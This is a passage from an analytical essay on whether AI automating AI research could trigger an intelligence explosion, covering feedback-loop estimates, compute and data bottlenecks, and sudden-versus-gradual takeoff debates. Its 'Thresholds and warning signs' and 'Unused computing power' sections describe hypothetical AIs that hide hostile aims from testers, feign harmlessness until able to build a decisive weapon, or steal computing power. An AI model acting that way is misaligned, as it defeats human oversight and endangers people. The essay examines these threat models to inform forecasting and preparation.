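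The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain because it depends on r. If r were 1.2, the lowest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would be about 13 per cent. If r were 1.9, the highest, the threshold would be about 8 per cent, and a return of 9 per cent would already be enough. So AI is below the threshold only if r is less than about 1.8 or the true return is below 9 per cent. The survey's weaknesses make a return below 9 per cent quite likely.

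### Why Naam thinks the gap is much larger

The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam, usually an optimist about technology, thinks the loop is much too weak to sustain itself. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger. The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is less than a factor of two. Yet the chart that accompanies Naam's estimate refers to a model from the Elasticity Institute, the research group to which Cunningham and all the co-authors belong. The difference therefore seems to come more from the model's inputs than from its equations.

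The third link leaves the most room for disagreement. Besides asking engineers, Cunningham and colleagues suggest a way to estimate it from spending, which multiplies two quantities:

- How many extra AI researchers one ECI point is worth. Older estimates imply that a one-point improvement is as useful as having 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers of the previous quality.
- The share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. No company has published this.

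Suppose the share is a tenth. Then 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers would raise total research effort by only 1.5 to 3 per cent. Since the threshold is 15 per cent, the loop would be 5 to 10 times too weak, which is exactly Naam's range. Other reasonable assumptions produce a similar gap:

| Assumption about the third link | Research gain per ECI point | How many times too weak |
|---|---|---|
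| Fourfold gain over 16 points, applied to all research | 9% | 1.8 |
| Fourfold gain, applied only to human work (a third of spending) | 3% | 5.3 |
| Twofold gain, applied to all research | 4% | 3.6 |
| 1.4-fold gain, applied to all research | 2% | 7.3 |
| Spending method, with a tenth spent on running AI | 1.5–3% | 5–10 |

The 1.4-fold and twofold gains are the ends of the range in a METR survey of technical workers. The figure of a third comes from an estimate of the share of model training costs that went on researchers' pay. Naam need not have used any of these numbers, but they show that 9 per cent is close to the most favourable reading of the evidence. An average gap of around fivefold over the past two years is at least as plausible as one of less than twofold.

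Such a gap could close quickly, though. In the spending method, the loop gets stronger in proportion to the share of research spending that goes on running AI. If the share were half, each ECI point would raise research effort by 7.5 to 15 per cent. If AI did all the research and running it took all the spending, each point would raise effort by 15 to 30 per cent, which is at or above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less. It can't grow 100-fold again if it is now above 1 per cent, but it may still have a long way to rise. We therefore can't infer much from the strength of today's loop about how strong it would be after full automation.

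*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's other arguments: AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, faster progress will take exponentially more money and computing power, and there was no sign of acceleration. METR's estimate has since weakened the last argument. Smith also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As with chips, that makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because r could still be above 1.

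Naam's more recent argument concerns the gap between benchmarks and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used ECI scores to estimate that, at the start of September 2026, the best AI could complete, with 80 per cent reliability, tasks that would take a person 26.7 hours. OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work gave estimates of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes, which are 133 and 177 times shorter.

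If these comparisons are fair, an extra ECI point may add much less to research than it appears to, which would weaken the third link. But the comparisons leave out Anthropic, which has not released equally detailed data and whose models may be ahead. AI can also be useful for research without reliably completing long tasks, if people or other AI systems can easily discard the failures.

### Growth spurts

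Even if the loop became strong enough, it might later weaken. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and they show how this could produce a "growth spurt", a period of acceleration that later dies down.

Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process 10 times as efficient, total computation falls from 100 units to 55, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Making the process 100 times as efficient lowers the total to 50.5 units. However much that process improves, training can never become more than twice as efficient, because the other process still uses 50 units. Progress would stall until AI learned to improve the other process too.

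A growth spurt could also end because an improvement has a natural limit. Kernels, the small programs that carry out a network's basic calculations on a chip, might use half of the chip's theoretical capacity, in which case better kernels could at most double the speed. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve much more.

AI is likely to help most with research where it can check its results easily. For example, testing whether a change makes a finished model run faster takes little time, and the result is clear. A new network design is harder to judge because it might work well in a small model and fail in a large one. Early gains from automated research may therefore come mainly from the easier kind of work, and a company could mistake them for the start of a lasting explosion. But even a temporary acceleration might matter a great deal if it made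 AI good enough to work on the harder problems.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even a lasting acceleration could be confined to the narrow capabilities that AI needs to improve algorithms. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the condition for broad capabilities to accelerate as well has an extra term, which measures whether each percentage gain in efficiency adds more or less to those capabilities than the one before. If each gain adds less, the term is negative and the condition is harder to meet.

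Cunningham and colleagues think this term is close to zero for the ECI, because scores have risen by about the same amount with each doubling of training computation over a very wide range. But the ECI is made up of benchmarks, which Naam points out favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark. A steady rise in the ECI is therefore good evidence about narrow capabilities but much weaker evidence about broad ones.

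An acceleration limited to narrow capabilities could still transform mathematics, programming and parts of chemistry while progress in messier work remained slow. The acceleration might also broaden, since an AI trying to raise its benchmark scores could discover a general advance, such as a way of learning from far fewer examples. But the AI could run out of narrow improvements before it found one. An intelligence explosion could therefore start and then stop short of superintelligence because of diminishing returns.

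### Data that could settle the question

AI companies already have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much computation they used to train recent models, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. The computation figures would narrow the estimates of efficiency growth, and the spending figures would show how fast research effort is growing. Together they would give a better estimate of r. The spending figures would also replace the guess of a tenth in the calculation that matches Naam's range.

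Testing the third link requires an experiment, and Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial of how much a more capable model adds to researchers' productivity. Suppose a company gave some teams its latest model and others a model five ECI points lower. If each point raises productivity by 15 per cent, which is the threshold, the teams with the better model should get about twice as much research done. At 9 per cent per point they should get about 54 per cent more done, and at 1.5 to 3 per cent about 8 to 16 per cent more.

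The trial would have to count research results, because other measures can rise much faster. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but nobody knows how much research that represents. The company would also need to repeat the trial with each new generation of models, since the return per point may be rising.

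## Could limits on computing power, data or time stop it?

The estimates of r account for crowding and the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but for little else that could hold research back. AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments, data to learn from and time for training runs to finish. A shortage of any of these might prevent progress from accelerating, cap its speed, or merely delay it. The difference matters because progress that accelerates until it hits a cap can still amount to an intelligence explosion.

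### A million researchers and no new chips

Imagine a company that needs one researcher and one experiment for every useful result. With 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a week, it gets 100 results a week. If a million AI researchers join without more chips, it still gets 100. Researchers and experiments are then perfect complements, meaning more of one is useless without more of the other. If researchers could get the same results by thinking harder instead of running experiments, the two would be substitutes, and the extra researchers would help enormously.

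Real research is somewhere in between. Economists describe where with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is 0 for perfect complements and rises as it gets easier to replace one input with the other. A common formula for two inputs that start out equally important is:

research effort = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here C is the computing power for experiments and L is the number of researchers, human or AI. Both start at 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × L. The table shows how many times research effort grows if C stays at 1:

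| Growth in researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| Million-fold | 2.0 | 14 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 16 | none | none |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however many researchers join. But the ceiling can be quite high if σ is only a little below 1. At σ = 0.8, research effort can rise up to 16-fold. With the crowding in the earlier worked example (λ = 0.7), the pace of progress could then rise up to sevenfold.

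Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what σ does to the condition for explosive growth when AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed:

- σ above 1: the condition is the same as before, that λ is greater than β.
- σ equal to 1: λ counts only in proportion to the researchers' share of the work. If that share is half, half of λ has to be greater than β. The case that exploded in the worked example (λ = 0.7, β = 0.5) would fizzle out.
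- σ below 1: growth is explosive only if ideas get easier to find as AI improves. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI, so Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over those years. If companies can easily replace staff with computing power, they should have bought a lot more of it per employee.

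When wages rose by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, the companies used about 2.6 per cent more computing power per employee. This gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which means that labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

However, this calculation treats a unit of computing power as equally useful for research in any year. The best models of 2024 are vastly larger than those of 2016, so researchers may learn very little about them from an experiment that was informative in 2016. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replace computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its main models. They calculate this by dividing the company's computing power for research by the amount its main training runs use.

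The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, researchers and full-size experiments are perfect complements, and a million AI researchers would add almost nothing without more chips.

The two versions disagree because computing power got cheaper while full-size experiments got more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold each year since 2010. A full-size experiment came to need so much more computing power that its price rose faster than wages. Companies nonetheless spent a growing share of their money on computing power, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments. The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models.

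There is some evidence against the first version. If it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but it changed it enormously. The second version has worse data, though. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each company used for research, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and every year. This assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

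Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split, with about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 going to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimate of σ if the ratio were off by the same factor every year, but the estimate is unreliable if the true ratio has been rising or falling.

When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently in one of their checks, their first estimate of σ drops from 2.58 to 0.89. They count this as a similar result, but a σ below 1 implies a ceiling. Under the formula above, that ceiling would be about 300-fold, which is too high to matter much, although a σ near 0 would matter a great deal.

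Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give randomly chosen teams extra researchers or extra computing power and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If managers expect little from either alone but a lot from both together, the inputs are complements.

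### Can small experiments replace big ones?

Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand of them for the price of one full-size experiment. But this is a one-off gain, and as Whitfill and Wu point out, it doesn't change the condition for an explosion unless extrapolation from small models keeps improving. If researchers and experiments are perfect complements, each doubling of the AI workforce has to come with experiments half as large. Going from a thousandth of full size to a millionth would allow only about ten doublings.

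Some discoveries also show their value only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Hans Gundlach and co-authors that efficiency in the first stage of training has improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. The transformer, for example, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when trained with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones when trained with little, so a team that tested it only in small models could have passed it over.

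This creates a second problem, because better algorithms may need larger training runs to be of any use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple equation:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

A is algorithmic efficiency, as before, and T is the computing power for training. If T is fixed at 100, capability rises with A until A reaches 100, and then stops at 10,000. AI researchers could keep discovering better algorithms, but these would not raise capability further without more chips. The gains from software would be capped even if experiments needed no computing power.

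AI researchers could also choose their experiments better. Chan and colleagues report that, in some situations, AI can already predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. If one experiment in ten now succeeds and AI raises that to one in two, the same chips yield five times as many successes. In this example, better selection can't increase the number of successes more than tenfold, because at that point every experiment succeeds, although the AI might also pick ideas that bring larger improvements. Chan and colleagues list other ways around the shortage, including software that lets each experiment use less computing power and improvements that need no experiments at all. For example, an AI can work out from the code alone that a program does the same calculation twice.

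A shortage of computing power therefore seems more likely to cap a software explosion than to prevent acceleration altogether. The cap could be very low if full-size experiments are necessary, or too high to notice if they aren't, and nobody outside the AI companies has the data to tell which.

### The last tenth of the work

Some research tasks, such as judging which problems are worth pursuing, may be much harder to automate than others. Suppose AI makes 90 per cent of the work 100 times faster and the other 10 per cent takes as long as before. The total time falls from 1 to 0.1 + 0.9/100, or 0.109, so the work as a whole is only about 9.2 times faster. People would then spend nearly all their time on the tenth that AI can't do.

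| Share of work AI can't speed up | Overall speed-up if AI does the rest 100 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 |
| None | 100 | no limit |

The calculation assumes that every task is necessary and that doing more of one can't make up for doing too little of another. Under that assumption, making AI faster soon stops helping. If people still did 10 per cent of the work, even AI that was a million times faster would speed up progress no more than tenfold. But a 9.2-fold speed-up would still compress a year's progress into 40 days.

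If humans must do a fixed share of the work, that share limits the speed-up, but it may shrink. Each time it halves, the maximum speed-up doubles. Davidson and colleagues model automation spreading from task to task as technology improves, and find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. Chan and colleagues stress that this shows what could happen in principle. Nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

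Greater efficiency alone isn't enough for AI to automate more research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency, which determines how much research AI gets out of each chip on tasks it can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Models that count only the number of AI researchers imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper rightly calls this implausible. If AI has the abilities of those students, doubling its efficiency is like doubling the number of students. So efficiency could rise very quickly while people still had to do the hardest tenth of the work.

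In Davidson and colleagues' model, AI can also relieve shortages by improving hardware and enlarging the economy. Better AI earns money, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better AI. In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the condition for acceleration, the strengths of the software loop and these economic loops must add up to more than 1. On the most favourable reading of the survey of Anthropic's engineers, the software loop is now at about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to contribute more than about 0.4.

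There are no good estimates of how much the economic loops contribute. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but their budgets come mainly from investors, who are paying for what they expect AI to do later. The economic loops are also slower than the software loop. They could make up for its weakness, but the acceleration would come later.

### Learning where nobody can check the answer

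AI has learned mostly from internet text and human demonstrations. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to demonstrate to a superhuman system how to do better.

Both problems are largely absent in mathematics and programming, because models can train on tasks whose answers a computer can check. This training requires no new human data beyond a supply of tasks.

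In biology, an AI often has to wait for cells to grow or patients to respond, and the result may be ambiguous. A thousand attempts, each depending on the one before, take about 17 hours if each check takes a minute and 83 years if each takes a month. Running many attempts at once helps only when they don't depend on one another.

Much of AI research is closer to programming than to biology, because an AI can change a training method, run it and measure the result. A lack of data therefore probably wouldn't stop the software loop from accelerating, but it would affect what the resulting AI is good at. A system that had become far better at writing and testing code could still know no more about a little-studied disease than published experiments reveal.

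Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues mention one estimate that most algorithmic progress has come from getting more out of the same data, in which case a shortage would hardly matter. They also cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of the text for the first stage of training. Developers can seemingly make the gain from filtering only once. Material for later training, such as practice problems with automatic marking, is easier to keep producing, and AI could help design it.

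### Training runs and factories

A leading model's main training run can take three months or more, however many AI researchers there are. Ord's work on generation time showed that rounds of a fixed length rule out a singularity, but progress could still speed up if each round brought a much larger gain. If efficiency triples every year and a new model appears every three months, each model is about 1.3 times as efficient as the last. For progress to be ten times as fast on the same timetable, each model would have to be about 16 times as efficient as the last.

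Companies could also shorten the rounds. Chan and colleagues point out that with better training methods, a model needs less training to reach a given level of ability. After a threefold gain, a one-month run could do what a three-month run did before. But a company that used the whole gain to save time would get a model no better than the old one, so it has to divide each gain between speed and quality. Companies could also keep improving one model through post-training, which takes far less time. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go. Training time therefore delays each round and would cap the acceleration if the gain per round couldn't grow.

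The delays are longer for chips. A new factory takes years to build, so hardware can't restart a stalled software explosion within months, though it might over several years. Forethought puts the chance that a loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production, the slowest of the three. More chips can run both more experiments and more AI researchers, so complementarity between the two doesn't hold back the chip production loop.

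A chip shortage wouldn't stop progress either. The world's stock of AI chips has recently more than tripled each year, about as fast as research effort has grown. If research effort could grow only as fast as that stock, AI progress would continue at roughly its present rate, and it would accelerate only if chip production did.

The stock of chips may not keep growing that fast, because it would eventually cost more than the whole economy could afford. Local opposition is another obstacle. According to figures from The Economist cited by Cunningham and colleagues, it stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, and developers had abandoned $85 billion worth of projects in three years.

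Better design also cannot always replace construction. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding is sceptical of runaway growth partly because most machines and power plants already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the highest efficiency that physics allows. Even perfect engineering could make them only about 2.5 to 7 times as efficient. Algorithms have had much more room to improve. The computation needed to match GPT-2, for example, has fallen 700-fold. AI software could therefore improve quickly while the supply of energy grew much more slowly.

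### Chollet's argument from bottlenecks

The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, thinks such bottlenecks are unavoidable. His 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* argues that intelligence is always part of a broader system and can't grow without limit on its own, as a "brain in jar". A human brain, for instance, depends on a human body and on other people. Chollet notes that children who grow up outside human society don't develop human intelligence, and he doubts that a human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body.

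Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He concludes that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems and that general intelligence doesn't exist.

Yudkowsky answered these points in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The theorem counts every possible world equally, including worlds without patterns. If all sequences of coin tosses were equally likely, you could learn nothing about the next toss from a thousand heads in a row. In the real world, a long run of heads is good evidence that the coin is biased, and a method that learns from such patterns will do better than one that doesn't. Some methods also recognise more kinds of pattern than others. A simple rule that counts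 heads and tails can detect a biased coin, but a person can also notice when the results strictly alternate. This reply seems decisive, because AI only has to work in the real world.

Yudkowsky uses Go to discuss the role of society. Human players learn from centuries of recorded games and from stronger opponents. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to DeepMind's AlphaGo, started with only the rules and became far better than any human in three days by playing against itself. Yudkowsky adds that human civilisation must also have taught itself, since people didn't learn from aliens.

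Go is an unusually favourable example, however, because its whole environment is a set of rules that a computer can run millions of times. AlphaGo Zero never had to wait for the world to respond. Chollet's point that intelligence depends on its environment is much stronger in biology, where researchers do have to wait. AI research falls between the two because its environment consists mainly of computers, which are fast but limited in number. How far his point applies there depends on the question that Whitfill and Wu tried to settle. If full-size experiments are necessary, Chollet is largely right about software explosions.

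Chollet's other main argument is that science already improves itself and has not exploded. In an interview on the AI Podcast (*François Chollet*), he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real and can speed things up. But he argues that no system exists in isolation, so improving one part turns another into the bottleneck. The number of scientific papers has risen steeply, but he thinks this measures the people and resources put into science rather than the progress made.

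Ramez Naam made a similar argument about companies in 2010, which Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Intel designed its new chips on computers that used its existing ones, so each improvement helped with the next. Despite this feedback loop, Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger.

These examples show that a feedback loop isn't enough for an explosion. But people have always done part of the work in science and at Intel, so both resemble the upper rows of the speed-up table, where speeding up the automated part helps less and less. We can't infer from them what happens once people do almost none of the work.

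Chollet would expect something else to become the bottleneck at that point, and he is probably right. Vinding names hardware production and energy as the likely candidates, and concludes that whether intelligence can explode depends on whether the economy can. That is true of growth that continues for long enough. But even if there will always be another bottleneck, that doesn't determine how much faster progress can get before reaching it. Existing chips could run millions of AI researchers. If those researchers can do without full-size experiments, a large burst of software progress could come first, without any new factories.

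## Would the change be sudden or gradual?

A burst of software progress that needed no new factories might take AI from the human level to far beyond it within a year or two. Progress that fast could still be smooth. Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where any two points a millimetre apart are at almost the same height even though the slope is very steep.

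Tom Davidson, a co-author of several of the models discussed above, predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that it would be significantly superhuman within another year. AI would take over the jobs a few at a time, so there would be no sudden jump. But a student who started a four-year degree at the 20 per cent point would graduate into a world with superhuman AI.

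### How to measure a takeoff

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, summarises his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). The categories are hard to apply because AI overtakes people at different tasks at different times, so nobody can say exactly when a takeoff begins.

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that needs no agreed starting point. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now, when output doubles roughly every 25 years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expected the economy to pass through the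 intermediate speeds, for example with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

The term "slow takeoff" is misleading. A takeoff that lasts a few years is slow by Christiano's test but only moderate on Bostrom's scale. A slow takeoff also changes the world earlier than a fast one, because weaker systems transform the economy before superintelligence exists. In a fast takeoff, life stays fairly normal until shortly before superintelligence arrives.

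AI Impacts looked for times when the world economy doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. It found only two likely cases, one between 10,000 and 4000 BC and the other between 4000 and 3000 BC. In every later acceleration, including the Industrial Revolution, the slower doubling came first. This favours Christiano's prediction, but only weakly, since people did all the inventing throughout that history.

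The answer affects how people should prepare. In a slow takeoff, governments would see the change coming, and researchers could test AI slightly below the human level before having to deal with anything stronger. A fast takeoff would give little warning, and whoever built the first such AI might control what followed. Warning helps only if people act on it, and Yudkowsky, commenting on Christiano's post, doubted that they would (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He pointed out that during the COVID-19 pandemic, which arrived in fairly predictable waves, rich countries did not scramble to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses.

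### Many small steps or one missing insight

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this on a blog in late 2008. Hanson expected AI to develop much as industry did. Different people invented gears, steam engines and railways over decades, each building on what came before, and industrialisation didn't happen at any single moment. British economic output rose smoothly through the Industrial Revolution, without a jump. Yudkowsky thought human-like AI would become superintelligent in anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting.

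Hanson also doubted that one project could keep its discoveries to itself for long, since rivals would copy them. This is a good reason to doubt that one project would get far ahead of the rest, but it doesn't show that AI as a whole would improve slowly. If ten companies took off within two months of one another, the world would still go through a fast takeoff. Copying still seems easy. Christiano said in a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), that security at the leading companies was weak enough that very powerful AI, or the methods for building it, might well leak or be stolen.

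Yudkowsky thinks a single discovery can matter more than many small steps. The Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that could fly, rather than enlarging one that almost worked. Similarly, Bitcoin had no predecessor with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. If intelligence depends on a missing insight of this kind, AI could remain a collection of useful tools until someone finds it.

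Christiano took over Hanson's side of the argument and simplified it. Whenever people can build something impressive, they could probably have built a slightly worse but still useful version a little earlier. Computers, ships and chess programs all improved this way. So AI that transforms the world over several years should come before AI that could transform it overnight.

Yudkowsky replied that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 per cent of the ability, let alone 95 per cent of the effect. AlphaGo added only a little to the AI methods of its day, yet it broke the trend in computer Go. DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, but only its successor, AlphaFold 2, was good enough to start replacing laboratory methods. People can always find a precursor to an invention in hindsight, but the precursor may not have given anyone much warning.

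Both sides can name real technologies that developed as they describe, so past technologies alone can't settle how AI will develop. AI's own recent history is more relevant, and in it weaker versions have repeatedly come first and found users. Language models went from failing at four-digit sums to solving famous open problems in about three years, and companies sold products at every stage. A missing insight, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, could still produce a jump.

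### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky has drawn two arguments from the evolution of human intelligence, and only one of them supports a jump.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* uses human evolution as evidence against steeply diminishing returns to improving intelligence. If every improvement required ten times as much evolution as the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken about ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but each took very roughly two million years. Yudkowsky adds that farming, science and computers never let people grow larger brains or run their neurons faster, whereas an AI could put its gains directly into better hardware and algorithms.

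Yudkowsky calls the simple comparison of intervals "incredibly oversimplified". Even if the comparison holds, it is evidence that progress could be fast, not that it would be discontinuous, since the fossil record between apes and humans contains a series of intermediate species.

The argument for a sudden change compares people with chimpanzees. Yudkowsky estimates that chimps have at least 95 per cent of the machinery of the human brain, but they have far less than 10 per cent of our effect on the world. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimps and again between chimps and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spacecraft. If AI works the same way, a system just short of the human level could be almost useless, and the next one could have an enormous effect.

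The change could also happen quickly. Humans and chimps separated about seven million years ago, which is about 1.4% of the roughly 500 million years that complex animals have existed. The same fraction of AI's 70-year history is about one year.

Christiano answers that evolution selected chimps for survival and reproduction, and an aptitude for science would have made little difference to either. So there may have been easy ways to make chimps much better at science that natural selection didn't favor. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales leap from almost nothing to millions. Real companies rarely make that mistake, and AI developers should also find the easy improvements early, because they try to make every model as useful as they can.

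Yudkowsky thinks this explains why evolution didn't select for general intelligence, but not why so few changes were needed to reach it. A modest number of genetic changes gave an ape the ability to master chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, none of which its ancestors had needed. So a small change to some designs can bring a very wide range of new abilities, and AI developers might come across such a design too.

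That shows a jump is possible, but Christiano's answer removes most of the reason to expect one. Astral Codex Ten likewise concludes that the chimp comparison is weak evidence for one. The effects of human intelligence were also gradual by the standards of a human life, since people with modern brains lived for many thousands of years before they began to farm.

AI has also departed from the pattern of a chimp-level mind that is useless until the last step. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that GPT-3 was less deeply general than a chimp but far better at producing human text, and he accepted that this kind of broad, shallow learning might follow a smoother path. Since then, AI has become good enough to write software and prove theorems, though it is still well short of people in some respects.

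### Thresholds and warning signs

A jump could also come from crossing a threshold. When Enrico Fermi's team started the Chicago reactor that Yudkowsky uses as a comparison, they pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in six-inch steps. After each step, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the number would keep rising.

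The arithmetic is simple. If each neutron leads on average to k new ones, and k is below 1, then one neutron from outside eventually produces a total of 1/(1 − k):

| k | Total neutrons produced by one from outside |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

As the reactor's control rod moved steadily out, k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, rose smoothly. But the small increase from 0.999 to 1.0006 turned a steady reaction into runaway growth. AI that improves AI has a similar threshold, at the point where the feedback becomes strong enough to sustain itself.

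However, the table also shows that someone tracking the count would get plenty of warning before a reactor reached the threshold. The count grows tenfold each time the gap to 1 shrinks to a tenth of its size. In the models of AI research discussed earlier, feedback below the threshold multiplies the progress from extra staff and chips in the same way. A loop with a strength of 0.6, the most favourable current estimate, would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast as with no feedback. At 0.9, progress would be ten times as fast. Companies should therefore see a marked acceleration before the loop becomes self-sustaining, unless a single new model takes it from well below the threshold to well above.

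Christiano makes the same point without the mathematics. He argues that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, and that the mediocre version will already speed up progress. He accepts that growth would eventually run away, but sees no reason to expect a sudden jump.

Some thresholds depend on circumstances rather than ability. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants to act against its operators but can hide only 95 per cent of what it is doing. It does nothing, because they would catch it. A slightly better AI that can hide everything goes ahead, so a small difference in ability completely changes the behaviour. Christiano's argument about weaker versions fails here, because the weaker version has a reason not to show what it would do. In a similar example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months and needs an IQ of 800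 to build a decisive weapon, so its best strategy is to seem harmless for a year.

These examples depend on the AI having hostile aims and being able to fool the people testing it. If both are true, the world could change abruptly even though the AI had improved smoothly.

### Unused computing power

A new method could also produce a jump if there were already far more chips than the old methods could use well. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the first AI able to sustain its own improvement buys or steals access to many times more computing power, and needs no new chip factories until it is far more capable.

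Christiano would expect someone to have scaled up a weaker system first. That is roughly what has happened, since the leading companies already train their models on about as many chips as they can afford. If an exciting result persuaded a company to use ten times more computing power, as in one of Yudkowsky's examples, the increase would equal about a year and a half of growth at the recent rate, which would be noticeable but not much of a break from the trend.

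A larger jump could come from running the finished model. If it could replace AI researchers when its predecessor could only assist them, a company might gain the equivalent of millions of researchers within days. A shortage of chips for experiments could limit what they could do. The change would also be less abrupt if each model took over a few more research tasks than the last.

### How often past technologies have jumped

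AI Impacts tried to count jumps in past technologies rather than trade examples. According to its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers gathered possible cases from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. For each case, they chose something to measure, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day, and looked for historical data. Discover reported that they were offering $50 to $500 for strong examples.

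They measured each jump by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived at once. A jump of more than 10 years counted as moderate, and one of more than 100 as large. Nuclear weapons were the most extreme early find, equal to about 6,000 years of earlier progress in explosives. Another early find was a sudden improvement in high-temperature superconductors that began in 1986.

The final study, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), covered 37 trends. It reports ten events that clearly produced large jumps and five that clearly produced moderate ones. About a third of the trends had at least one large jump, which is more than one might guess from the smooth histories of computers and ships.

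But the researchers were looking for jumps, so AI Impacts (2015) treats the result as a loose upper limit on how common they are in similar technologies. It also warns that the data probably contain many small errors. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. It guesses that perhaps a third of these would meet the stricter standard that AI Impacts used, or about 8 per cent of the 50.

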